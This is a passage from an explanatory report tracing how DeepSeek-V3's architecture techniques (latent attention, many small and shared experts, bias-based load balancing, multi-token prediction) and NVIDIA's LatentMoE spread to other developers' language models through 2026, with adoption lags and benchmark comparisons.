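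Moonshot had already used V3's architecture, including MLA, in Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Moonlight-A3B* page dates the accompanying paper to 24 February 2025, two months after V3, so Moonshot needed much less than seven months to get MLA working. According to Moonshot AI's *Moonlight 16B A3B* model card, vLLM and SGLang could run Moonlight because it copied V3's architecture exactly and they already supported V3.

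Training a model as large as K2 took up at least part of the other five months. Moonshot trained K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek took a little under two months to pretrain V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips. Moonshot's training time would depend on how many chips it had, but a lag of a few months is hard to avoid at this size, even for a team that already understands the technique.

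### Why Moonshot kept DeepSeek-V3's design

Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), credits DeepSeek-V3 for the design. Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at Moonshot, explained the decision in a post soon after the release. Before training K2, the company ran many scaling experiments, training small models to predict how a design would perform at full size. No alternative beat V3's structure, and the best only matched it.

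Moonshot was already taking risks with K2's size and with Muon, a newer optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training). According to Liu, the company didn't want to add an unproven architecture, and saw no point in choosing a worse design just to be different. It kept V3's structure and changed only some settings. K2 also had to cost about as much to train and run as V3, which was near the limit of what Moonshot could afford.

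This is an insider's account, and neither the post nor the report gives results for the rejected designs. But the reasoning is plausible, because when architectures tie in small experiments, a developer has reason to choose the one that someone else has already tested at 671 billion parameters.

Moonshot made four changes. The last column gives Liu's estimate of what each one does to the cost of running the model.

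| Setting | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Effect when the model writes text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 | 2.5 GB more to read on each chip |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 5 GB less to read on each chip |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 | A few hundred megabytes more to read |
| Router picks experts by group | Yes | No | Moonshot balances the load in another way |

The size of the weights matters because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading them from memory. In Moonshot's experiments, adding experts improved the model even when the number of parameters used per token stayed the same, but it increased the amount to read. Halving the number of attention heads reduced that amount by more than the extra experts added. The saving is large because, with data-parallel attention, every chip holds its own copy of the attention weights.

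Fewer heads also meant less computation on long texts. *Kimi K2* reports that, at a length of 128,000 tokens, 128 heads would have needed 83% more computation than 64. In controlled comparisons, doubling the heads lowered the model's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Moonshot was building K2 for agents, which read long records of their own work, and judged that this improvement didn't justify the extra computation. The change didn't affect the KV cache, since the size of MLA's latent vector doesn't depend on the number of heads.

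The other two changes were minor. DeepSeek had left experts out of V3's first three layers. Moonshot found that the router overloaded some experts only in the first layer, so Moonshot used experts in all the others. It also dropped expert grouping, so the router could select from all 384 experts, because they were spread over so many chips that grouping no longer helped much.

MLA caused one problem that DeepSeek could not have warned about, because DeepSeek had trained V3 with a different optimizer, AdamW. When Moonshot trained a medium-sized model with Muon, some attention scores rose above 1,000, which can make training unstable. A common remedy, QK-norm, does not suit MLA because it needs the full keys, which an MLA model does not rebuild when it runs. Moonshot instead invented QK-Clip, which scales down the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys whenever that head's highest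 score exceeds 100. It leaves the shared positional key alone, because changing it would affect every head. Moonshot trained K2 with QK-Clip, and the model had no sudden jumps in error during training.

### Z.ai's difficulties with MLA

Z.ai used GQA in GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, then switched its flagship to MLA with GLM-5 in February 2026, 14 months after DeepSeek-V3. It had first used MLA in a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, much as Moonshot had done with Moonlight. Its report, *GLM-5*, describes what went wrong more openly than most such reports do.

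Like Moonshot, Z.ai trained with Muon, and in its tests MLA did worse than GQA with eight sets of keys and values. GQA scored 53.3 to MLA's 48.9 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning questions, and 38.5 to 33.5 on HumanEval, a programming test. Whether MLA performs better seems to depend on the rest of the training method, so DeepSeek's results don't show that it is always both smaller and better.

Z.ai traced the problem to how Muon adjusts each matrix update so that no single direction dominates. It had applied this adjustment to whole up-projection matrices, which serve all the heads together. Its solution, Muon Split, cuts these matrices into one piece per head and adjusts each piece's update separately, so different heads can change at different rates. MLA's scores rose to 51.8 on BBH and 36.7 on HumanEval, and attention scores remained stable without clipping. Z.ai concluded that MLA now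 matched GQA. This slightly overstates the result, since GQA still led on three of the four benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.6 points.

Other developers may not be able to reuse this fix unchanged. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) tested the per-head split on GPT-2 Small, a tiny model with ordinary attention. The split version learned faster at first, but the unsplit version later overtook it, and splitting the matrices into groups of several heads worked better than either. A result from such a small model is weak evidence about GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, but it suggests that the best way to combine Muon with attention is still unsettled.

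Z.ai also complained about how much computation MLA needs. With the shortcut described above, each head compares 576 numbers for every earlier token, whereas a typical GQA head compares 128. MLA therefore reads less memory but does more arithmetic. *GLM-5* says that DeepSeek chose V3's number of heads to suit NVIDIA's H800 chip, and that this number suited other hardware poorly. This mattered to Z.ai, which had adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms. Z.ai cut the number of heads by a third and enlarged each head from 192 to 256 numbers, which kept training computation the same but reduced the computation needed to generate text. Benchmark scores barely changed.

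Both companies therefore had to do their own research before they could use a technique that DeepSeek had fully described. A developer that uses DeepSeek's optimizer and similar chips may find the technique easier to adopt.

### Why most models still use GQA

In the December 2026 copy of Raschka's gallery, 36 of 138 models use MLA or a close variant, and 96 use GQA or a relative. The 36 models come from 13 developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral, Z.ai, InclusionAI, Sarvam, Meituan, Motif, AMD, Tencent, Baidu, Sber and Fireworks. Excluding DeepSeek itself and Fireworks, which inherited MLA by building on Kimi K3, 11 developers in the gallery chose to adopt it. OpenBMB also adopted it, in MiniCPM3, which is not in the gallery, bringing the total to 12.

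Developers rarely explain why they did not use a technique, but some probably avoided MLA because it is harder to implement than GQA, as Raschka notes, and can reduce quality at first, as Z.ai's experience suggests. Another likely reason is that its savings matter most for large models that handle long texts. Sarvam, for example, used MLA in its 105-billion-parameter model and GQA in its 30-billion-parameter model.

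Developers also have other ways to shrink the cache. In Google's Gemma 3, five out of every six layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, so those layers never need to store more than that. If the GQA model in the cache table above used the same pattern, its cache for 100,000 tokens would fall from 25 gigabytes to about 4.4, less than MLA's 7, but most of its layers could no longer attend to distant tokens. Of the gallery's 96 GQA models, 40 use sliding windows or a similar local pattern, and another 20 replace some attention layers with recurrent or linear ones, whose memory use doesn't grow with the text. MLA would save much less memory in these 60 models than it does for the model in the table.

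A developer can also succeed without any of these methods. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes MiniMax M2.5, released in February 2026, as a classic design with plain GQA. It was far more popular than GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Raschka attributes this partly to the model's size, since a model with 230 billion parameters is cheap to run whatever its attention design.

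Developers can convert an existing GQA model to MLA. *TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025) shows that any GQA layer can be rewritten as an MLA layer with a cache of the same size, while some MLA layers have no GQA equivalent. The paper's converted Qwen2.5-7B has more flexible keys and values but still stores 1,024 numbers per token in each layer. To get a smaller cache, a developer has to compress the model further and probably train it more.

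Seven of the 16 large-model developers in the DSA calculation had released an MLA model by late November 2026: Moonshot, Mistral, Z.ai, InclusionAI, Sarvam, Motif and Tencent. That is less than half (44%), so the median lag is longer than 30 months. DSA is now 14 months old and four of the 16 have adopted it, whereas only Moonshot had adopted MLA when it was the same age. The comparison is somewhat biased against MLA, because the list consists of developers active in 2026 and some of them may not have been training large models in mid-2025.

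MLA probably helped DSA spread faster. Of the gallery's 14 DSA models, 13 also belong to the MLA family. A developer that already had MLA could add DSA through further training alone. For example, Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that the layers Moonshot switched to DSA in Kimi K3.1 Pro had used MLA in K3.

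## How quickly did other developers take up many small experts?

DeepSeek published another of V3's main techniques, a mixture of many small experts, in January 2024, four months before MLA. It has spread much further than MLA. Of the 16 large-model developers in the DSA and MLA calculations, seven had used MLA by late November 2026. Raschka's gallery shows that at least 14 of the 16 had released a 2026 model with 128 or more experts in each MoE layer. The gallery's cards for the other two, Z.ai and Sarvam, don't give the number of experts.

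### How DeepSeek divided the experts

Earlier MoE models had a few large experts. Mistral's Mixtral, for example, had eight per layer and ran two of them for each token. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng et al., 2024) argued that this design wastes parameters because each expert has to learn many unrelated things and several experts learn the same common knowledge.

DeepSeek split the experts into smaller ones to make them more specialised. An expert expands a token's vector into a wider one and then shrinks it back to its original size. If the wider vector has a quarter as many numbers, the expert has a quarter of the parameters and needs a quarter of the computation. A developer can therefore replace each expert with four small ones and run four times as many for each token without changing the model's size or the amount of computation it needs.

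Splitting experts into smaller ones gives the router many more combinations to choose from. If two of 16 experts run, there are 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four and eight of the 64 run, there are 4,426,165,368 possible sets.

To reduce the duplication, DeepSeek added shared experts, which process every token whatever the router picks. The idea is that they learn the common knowledge, so the other experts don't have to. If h is the token's vector, the layer's output is

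y = h + Σₛ Eₛ(h) + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(h),

where the first sum runs over the shared experts, the second over the experts that the router picked, and gᵢ is the router's score for expert i. The router picks fewer experts to make up for the shared ones, so the cost stays the same. Dai and colleagues credit an early version of the shared expert to a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and colleagues, who had proposed it for engineering reasons.

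In DeepSeek's tests, a 2-billion-parameter model of this kind matched a 2.9-billion-parameter model of an older design, GShard, whose experts had 1.5 times as many parameters and needed 1.5 times the computation. DeepSeek also trained a 16-billion-parameter version that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 7B with about 40% of the computation. It released the weights of this version, which could run on a single chip with 40 gigabytes of memory.

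### Balancing the load without an auxiliary loss

An MoE model can easily end up using only a few of its experts. The router sends more tokens to some of them early in training, and the rest never get enough to learn from. Uneven use also slows a model whose experts are on different chips, because the other chips wait for the busiest one.

The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce along with the prediction error:

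L = α Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ.

Here fᵢ measures how many tokens expert i receives, Pᵢ is its average router score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is large when the experts with the most tokens also have the highest scores. But the penalty pulls the weights away from the values that best predict the next token, so α must be large enough to even out the load without making the model worse.

DeepSeek found a way to balance the load without this penalty. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, gave each expert a bias bᵢ, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks experts. After each training step, the software counts the tokens that each expert received, cᵢ, and compares them with the average, c̄:

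bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(c̄ − cᵢ).

The bias of an overloaded expert falls by a small fixed amount u, and the bias of an underused one rises by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts the router picks. Suppose expert A has a score of 0.60 and expert B a score of 0.58, but A has been overloaded and its bias has fallen to −0.03. The router compares 0.57 with 0.58 and picks B. The layer then weights B's output by its original score of 0.58.

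The table gives DeepSeek's results for two small models. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The last column shows how far the busiest expert's load exceeded an even share, averaged over the layers.

| Model size | Method | Perplexity | Excess load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Auxiliary loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion parameters | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion parameters | Auxiliary loss | 7.97 | 52% |
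| 3 billion parameters | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

The load became much more even, but perplexity improved only slightly. According to *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025), the method first appeared in DeepSeek-V3, which came out four months after the paper on the method.

The spread of DeepSeek's bias method for balancing load is harder to date than that of small experts, because few of the gallery's cards cover load balancing. Tencent's Hy3-preview, released in April 2026, uses an expert bias. NVIDIA's researchers have combined DeepSeek's bias with a very weak auxiliary loss (α = 0.0001) in large test models.

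### Uptake before DeepSeek-V3

The best-documented early adopter is the Allen Institute, which released OLMoE in September 2024, eight months after DeepSeekMoE. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE and Databricks's DBRX had already come out by then, and both divided each layer into more experts than Mixtral did, so the first outside use came less than eight months after DeepSeekMoE.

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, credited DeepSeek for small experts and tested them in controlled comparisons before using them. Moving from eight experts with one active to 32 with four active improved results on HellaSwag and MMLU by about 10% after 130 billion training tokens. A further split, to 64 experts with eight active, multiplied the number of possible combinations by about 123,000 but improved results by only another 1% to 2%.

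OLMoE's developers stopped at 64 experts. A study by Krajewski and colleagues had predicted that 256 would be best for OLMoE's computing budget, but its formula assumed a much shorter training run for a model of that size.

Later tests also suggest that experts can be split too finely. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compared 64, 128, 256 and 512 experts in two small models while keeping their total and active parameters about the same. The smaller model did best with 256 experts and the larger one with 128. With 512 experts, the prediction error was 0.21% and 0.58% above the best result. These differences are small, and they may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

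### Whether V3 caused the spread

The table shows how some later models compare with OLMoE and V3. Shared experts are not included in the first two counts.

| Model | Developer | Date | Experts per layer | Active per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Allen Institute | September 2024 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 256 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 2025 | 128 | 8 | 0 |
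| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 384 | 8 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | 16 March 2026 | 128 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 (25B version) | Google | 2 April 2026 | 128 | 8 | 1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 21 September 2026 | 384 | 8 | 0 |
| Ling 3.0 (560B version) | InclusionAI | 13 October 2026 | 512 | 8 | 1 |

DeepSeek-V3 can't have started the spread, since at least three developers had moved towards smaller experts before it existed. V3 probably had little influence on Alibaba's use of them. Alibaba had already used small experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, and Qwen3 doesn't look like a copy of V3's design because it has neither MLA nor a shared expert.

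V3 probably sped up adoption by other developers, though nobody can say how many would have switched without it. Moonshot took its expert design directly from V3 and then increased the number of experts. Mistral, whose Mixtral had popularised the eight-expert layout, later released Mistral Small 4 with 128 experts, a shared expert and MLA. Because Mistral changed all three at once, it most likely borrowed them together, and DeepSeek's models are the obvious source. V3 also showed that small experts work in a model almost a hundred times larger than OLMoE, which has only 6.9 billion parameters. Nobody had that evidence in September 2024.

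Some developers chose a coarser design even after V3. Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss ran fewer experts per token than V3 did. The American company Arcee released Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, in January 2026, and Raschka describes it as coarse-grained.

### Why some developers dropped the shared expert

DeepSeek had introduced small experts and shared experts together, but other developers treated them as separate choices. OLMoE's developers compared a model that ran four of 32 experts with one that ran three of 31 plus a shared one. The two performed about equally, though the model with the shared expert was slightly worse. They suggested that this was because always running one expert cuts the router's possible combinations from 35,960 to 4,495. This explanation is doubtful, since the number of combinations mattered little in their own test of smaller experts.

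Alibaba used shared experts in earlier models but left them out of Qwen3. Raschka remarked on this in his architecture comparison, and Junyang Lin, one of Qwen3's developers, replied that the team had not found a significant enough improvement from shared experts and was worried about optimising inference with them. He added that he had no straight answer.

Other evidence favours keeping a shared expert. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) varied the proportion of active experts that were shared from zero to 83.3%, while holding computation and model size constant. Prediction error was usually lower with a small proportion than with none or a large one. The paper recommends using a single shared expert. This may be compatible with OLMoE's result, because its shared expert made up a quarter of the active experts, compared with a ninth in V3.

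According to the gallery, 11 of the 16 large developers on the list have at least one 2026 model with a shared expert. They include Alibaba, which had brought the shared expert back by Qwen3.6 in April 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models have none, and the cards for the remaining four developers don't include this information. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and Mistral Large 3 also kept the shared expert, while OpenAI left it out of gpt-oss.

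### How LatentMoE makes experts cheaper

NVIDIA has since found another way to fit in more experts. DeepSeek had narrowed the wide vector inside each expert. NVIDIA's design, LatentMoE, instead shrinks the vector that goes into the expert and comes out of it. According to Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, the layer first computes

z = W↓ h,

where h has d numbers and the compressed vector z has only ℓ. The chosen experts work on z, and a second matrix, W↑, expands their combined output back to d numbers. The router and any shared experts still use the full vector h. Raschka compares the idea to MLA.

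The compression speeds up two slow operations in running an MoE model. When a service handles few requests at a time, its chips spend most of their time reading the experts' weights from memory. Elango and colleagues calculated that for Qwen3-235B on 64 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, each expert would need at least 1,418 tokens per step before arithmetic became the limit. In a service that has to respond quickly, an expert typically gets a few hundred. When a service handles many requests at once, the slow operation is sending tokens' vectors between the chips that hold different experts. In the same example, this takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. Shrinking the vectors reduces the time for both operations in proportion.

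A developer who shrinks the vector can keep the model smaller or add more experts. If the vector shrinks by a factor of four, each expert's weights do too, so the model can hold four times as many experts and run about four times as many per token with roughly the same total weights and computation. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) compares a standard model, which used vectors of 4,096 numbers and ran six of 128 experts per token, with a LatentMoE model, which compressed the vectors to 1,024 numbers and ran 22 of 512.

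Compressing the vector too far loses information the experts need. NVIDIA tested LatentMoE at up to 95 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and reported that it was consistently more accurate than standard MoE for the same computation and number of parameters.

### From Nemotron 3 to Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open

NVIDIA described LatentMoE in its Nemotron 3 white paper in December 2025 and published a fuller paper in January 2026. On 11 March 2026, it released the first large model to use LatentMoE, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The next table lists the models that use LatentMoE or a similar design, with lags in calendar months after the white paper.

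| Model | Developer | Date | Lag in months | Vector size | Active experts | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | 11 March 2026 | – | 4,096 to 1,024 | 22 of 512 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 27 July 2026 | 7 | – | 16 of 896 | 2 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 15 October 2026 | 10 | 8,192 to 4,096 | 8 of 256 | 0 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | Baidu | 5 November 2026 | 11 | – | 10 of 512 | 1 |
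| Marin base model | Marin | 17 November 2026 | 11 | 6,144 to 3,072 | 8 of 384 | 2 |
| Olala v1.0 Mini | Olala | 19 November 2026 | 11 | 1,536 to 384 | 6 of 256 | 1 |

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of adoption. Moonshot calls its version Stable LatentMoE, and Raschka considers it essentially the same as the one in Nemotron 3 Ultra, the larger NVIDIA model that followed in June. He describes K3 as a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, Moonshot's 48-billion-parameter model from 2025, with LatentMoE as the only new component. The seven-month lag would be four months if counted from the first released weights, but the white paper had already given enough detail to build the technique.

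Moonshot also adopted LatentMoE at its first opportunity, in K3. Its earlier 2026 releases, Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, all kept K2's architecture. Measured in new designs instead of months, Moonshot's lag was therefore zero. It had less than seven months to adopt the technique, because it also had to train K3 before the end of July.

Developers can now turn on LatentMoE in NVIDIA's training library with a single setting for the size of the compressed vector, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). This may have helped the later adopters, although the gallery doesn't record which software they used.

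Ten months may overstate Meta's lag. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap* reports that Meta had promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2 when it released the smaller Muse Glimmer in August. If Muse Spark Open is that version, Meta had probably settled the design well before October, but outsiders couldn't see it until the weights came out. Meta may also have developed part of the design independently, since it differs from NVIDIA's in halving the vectors instead of quartering them and in having no shared expert.

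Five outside developers used LatentMoE within 11 months, while two used DSA over the same time. But only one of the five, Moonshot, is on the list of 16 large-model developers, whereas both DSA adopters are. The gallery may omit some adopters, since Raschka left LatentMoE out of his diagram of K3 to save space. Adoption may also speed up as developers train new models, because LatentMoE changes the shape of every expert and is hard to add to a finished model.

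## How quickly did multi-token prediction spread after DeepSeek-V3?

DeepSeek-V3 also popularised multi-token prediction (MTP), in which a model learns to predict several future tokens at each position instead of one. This time the idea came from a competitor, Meta, whose researchers published it in April 2024. DeepSeek used a modified version in V3 eight months later. Xiaomi released a small model with MTP five months after V3, and Z.ai released a flagship with it within eight months. By the end of April 2026, at least half of the 16 large-model developers on the earlier list had used MTP, but there is no clear sign of it in Meta's own open models of 2026.

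### Meta's parallel heads

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave a model n output heads instead of one. (These have nothing to do with attention heads.) Every head starts from the same vector, which the main body of the model computes for the current position, and head i predicts the token i places ahead. The training loss adds up their errors:

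L = −Σₜ Σᵢ log Pᵢ(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ),

where i runs from 1 to n, xₜ is the token at position t, and Pᵢ is the probability that head i gives to the correct token. Ordinary training is the case n = 1.

Gloeckle and colleagues removed a layer from the main body for each head they added, so the models they compared had the same number of parameters. They trained models of six sizes on code, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters. MTP made the small models worse and the large ones better. The 13-billion-parameter model with MTP solved 12% more problems on the programming test HumanEval, and 17% more on a similar test, MBPP, than the same-sized model without it.

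The results on ordinary language were less encouraging. A 7-billion-parameter model that predicted two tokens only matched a model trained the usual way on multiple-choice tests, and one that predicted four did worse. On school mathematics problems, predicting two tokens was clearly better after 200 billion training tokens but worse after 500 billion. So in April 2024, developers of large general-purpose models had only modest evidence that MTP would help.

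### DeepSeek's sequential module

Each of Meta's heads has to guess without knowing the tokens in between. After "She lives in New", for example, the second head must predict the word after next without knowing whether the next one is "York" or "Delhi". The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits Gloeckle and colleagues for the idea, but DeepSeek's version predicts the extra tokens one after another. To predict the token two places ahead of position i, an added module combines the main model's vector hᵢ with the embedding (input vector) of the next token, tᵢ₊₁:

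h′ = M [norm(hᵢ) ; norm(Emb(tᵢ₊₁))].

The semicolon means that the two vectors, of 7,168 numbers each, are placed end to end, and the learned matrix M reduces the result to 7,168 numbers again. One transformer layer processes h′, and the main model's own output layer turns the result into probabilities. More modules can continue the chain, each starting from the output of the one before. With D modules, the total loss is

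L = L₀ + (λ/D) Σₖ Lₖ,

where L₀ is the ordinary next-token loss, Lₖ is the average error of module k, and λ controls how much the extra predictions matter. V3 has a single module. DeepSeek set λ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and to 0.1 for the other 4.8 trillion.

### Whether MTP makes the model better

MTP may improve the main model by giving it more to learn from at each position and by teaching it to prepare for tokens further ahead. The main model would keep this benefit even if the developer deleted the MTP module after training. DeepSeek tested for the benefit by training models of two sizes with and without the module on the same data, then removing the module before evaluation. The table gives some of the results.

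| Benchmark | 15.7 billion parameters, without MTP | With MTP | 228.7 billion parameters, without MTP | With MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| NaturalQuestions (facts) | 22.7 | 22.3 | 27.2 | 28.5 |
| Prediction error on the Pile (lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |

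Multi-token prediction raised DeepSeek's smaller model's scores on eight of ten benchmarks and its larger model's on nine. The gain was largest in programming, where Meta had also found the clearest improvement. But the models' error on the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, hardly changed, so the technique did not make them noticeably better at predicting the next token. DeepSeek reports only one pair of models at each size, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

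*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that this comparison doesn't account for the extra training time MTP needs. Judging from V3's dimensions, the module adds roughly 4% to the computation per token, more than half of it from running the large output layer a second time. The models were therefore trained on equal data but with slightly different amounts of compute, though the difference is probably too small to explain a nine-point gain on HumanEval.

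### How drafting speeds up generation

The other benefit of MTP is faster text generation. An MTP module can draft a token that the main model then checks, a method called speculative decoding. In each pass, the main model processes its latest confirmed token together with the draft of the next one. The software compares the draft with the main model's own prediction for that position. If they match, it keeps the draft and also gets the following token from the same pass. If they differ, it uses the main model's prediction instead. Checking two tokens takes little longer than producing one because the chip has to read much the same weights from memory either way.

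Each pass produces one token, plus the draft token if the main model accepts it. DeepSeek measured an acceptance rate of 85% to 90%, which gives an average of 1.85 to 1.90 tokens per pass. It reported that V3 generated text 1.8 times as fast with the module, so each pass must have taken about 3% to 6% longer. Zhao and colleagues later reported an acceptance rate of 80% to 90% in practical use, with the same speed-up. They added that MTP slightly reduces total throughput, probably because rejected drafts waste computation that a busy chip could have used for other requests.

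Drafting more tokens can save more time. On code, Gloeckle and colleagues' four-token model had an average of 2.5 out of three drafted tokens accepted, which made 3.5 tokens per pass, and it ran 3.0 times as fast. But later tokens are harder to draft correctly, especially for a module trained to draft only one. Z.ai addressed this in GLM-5 by training three MTP layers that share one set of weights. According to *GLM-5*, the model accepted 2.76 tokens at a time on Z.ai's private prompts, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

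### Uptake from MiMo to ERNIE

The table lists the earliest documented model with MTP from each of several developers. Some developers may have used MTP earlier, since much of the evidence for 2026 comes from Raschka's gallery, whose recent cards don't cover older models. Lags are in calendar months.

| Model | Developer | Date | Months after Meta's paper | Months after V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
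| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 8 | – |
| MiMo-7B | Xiaomi | May 2025 | 13 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | By August 2025 | 16 at most | 8 at most |
| LongCat-Flash | Meituan | 2025 | 20 at most | 12 at most |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | 2025 | 20 at most | 12 at most |
| MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax | By February 2026 | 22 at most | 14 at most |
| Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | 1 February 2026 | 22 | 14 |
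| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | 11 March 2026 | 23 | 15 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 23 April 2026 | 24 | 16 |
| Successor to Ling 2.5 | InclusionAI | 23 April 2026 | 24 | 16 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | Baidu | 5 November 2026 | 31 | 23 |

Xiaomi's report, *MiMo* (2025), names DeepSeek-V3 as the inspiration for its MTP module and cites Gloeckle and colleagues. Xiaomi used one MTP layer in pretraining because more layers had brought no improvement in its early tests. It then made two copies of that layer and trained them to draft further tokens, keeping the main model and the original layer fixed. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the main model accepted about 90% of the first layer's drafts and more than 75% of the third's. Xiaomi wanted faster generation because reasoning models write very long answers, in which the next few tokens are often easy to predict.

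Xiaomi set λ, the weight on the multi-token prediction loss, to 0.3 and later lowered it to 0.1, as DeepSeek had. Z.ai did the same, according to *GLM-4.5* (2025). Both teams probably copied DeepSeek's settings along with its design, though they could have reached the same values independently.

Eight of the 16 large-model developers on the list appear in the table by April 2026: Xiaomi, Z.ai, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, NVIDIA, Tencent and InclusionAI. The median lag after V3 was therefore at most 16 months. MLA had reached only seven of the same 16 developers 23 months after V3. MTP's lead may be larger than this, because some cards in the gallery omit it.

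MTP is easier to adopt than MLA because it leaves the rest of the model as it was. A developer can delete the module if it doesn't help, or add one later to an existing architecture. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano without MTP and added a predictor to the same architecture in August 2026. Z.ai's choices also fit this explanation, since it adopted MTP and DeepSeek's load-balancing method in GLM-4.5, well before it adopted MLA.

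### Which downloads include the module

A model runs without its MTP module, so a developer can train with MTP and omit the module from the release. The gallery lists the module's size separately for some models: 3.8 billion parameters for Tencent's Hy3-preview, 10 billion for Hy4-preview and 4 billion for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *GLM-4.5* includes the MTP layer in the model's total of 355 billion parameters. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each have three MTP layers, and the gallery marks those in Step 3.5 Flash as optional.

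The evidence is weaker for LongCat-Flash and Qwen3-Next. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists the LongCat and Qwen3-Next models among those that use DeepSeek's design, but this doesn't establish whether their downloads include the MTP module. The module can also be lost when someone else modifies a model. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has an MTP layer, but the fine-tuned version released by the American group Nous Research does not.

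### DeepSeek's move to a separate drafter

DeepSeek has since stopped using MTP in pretraining, at least in its latest Flash model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that the company replaced the module with a separate drafter, DSpark, trained after the main model's pretraining. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the method in July, two months before that model. DSpark reads vectors from several layers of the main model and drafts a block of tokens largely in parallel. It also estimates how likely the main model is to accept each drafted token, which helps the software decide how many to check.

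With a separate drafter, DeepSeek keeps the faster generation but gives up any benefit to the main model's training. It evidently decided it did not need that benefit, despite the gains it had reported for V3.

Other developers are also replacing MTP. MiniMax included a DSpark drafter in its successor to M3 on 19 October, three months after the DSpark paper. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) compared DSpark with three-token MTP on six mathematics and programming benchmarks, using a 285-billion-parameter model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and chose DSpark because it was faster. Xiaomi and Tencent have switched to similar drafters called DFlash and DFly2. StepFun, InclusionAI and Meituan still used MTP in models they released between September and November.

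The term "MTP" has become less precise. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an "MTP drafter", but Google's version is a small four-layer network that uses the main model's stored keys and values and serves only to speed up generation. *Efficient and Robust Drafting with Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports speed-ups of 1.69 and 2.18 times for the two smallest Gemma 4 models on a Samsung phone. The number of MTP adopters therefore depends on whether Google counts as one and whether DeepSeek still does.

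### Moonshot's omission and Meta's absence

Moonshot copied most of V3's architecture for Kimi K2 but left out MTP. *GLM-4.5* lists zero MTP layers for K2, and Raschka notes that Kimi K2.5 has none either. Moonshot's engineer explained four design changes, but not this one. Perhaps Moonshot doubted that MTP would improve the model, or preferred to serve more users at once rather than answer each one faster.

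It is harder to tell whether Meta has used MTP, its own idea. The gallery's cards for Meta's two open models of 2026, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, do not mention it. This is only weak evidence that the models lack a drafter, because the cards for Gemma 4 do not mention MTP either, and Gemma 4 has a drafter.

Even if Meta does use MTP, DeepSeek's version is the one that spread, partly because DeepSeek provided better evidence. Meta had tested MTP on models of up to 13 billion parameters and got mixed results on ordinary language, while DeepSeek had tested it on a model of 229 billion and then used it in a leading model that anyone could download. Timing also helped, because reasoning models became common soon after V3 and made fast generation more valuable. MTP might therefore have spread in 2025 even without DeepSeek's example.

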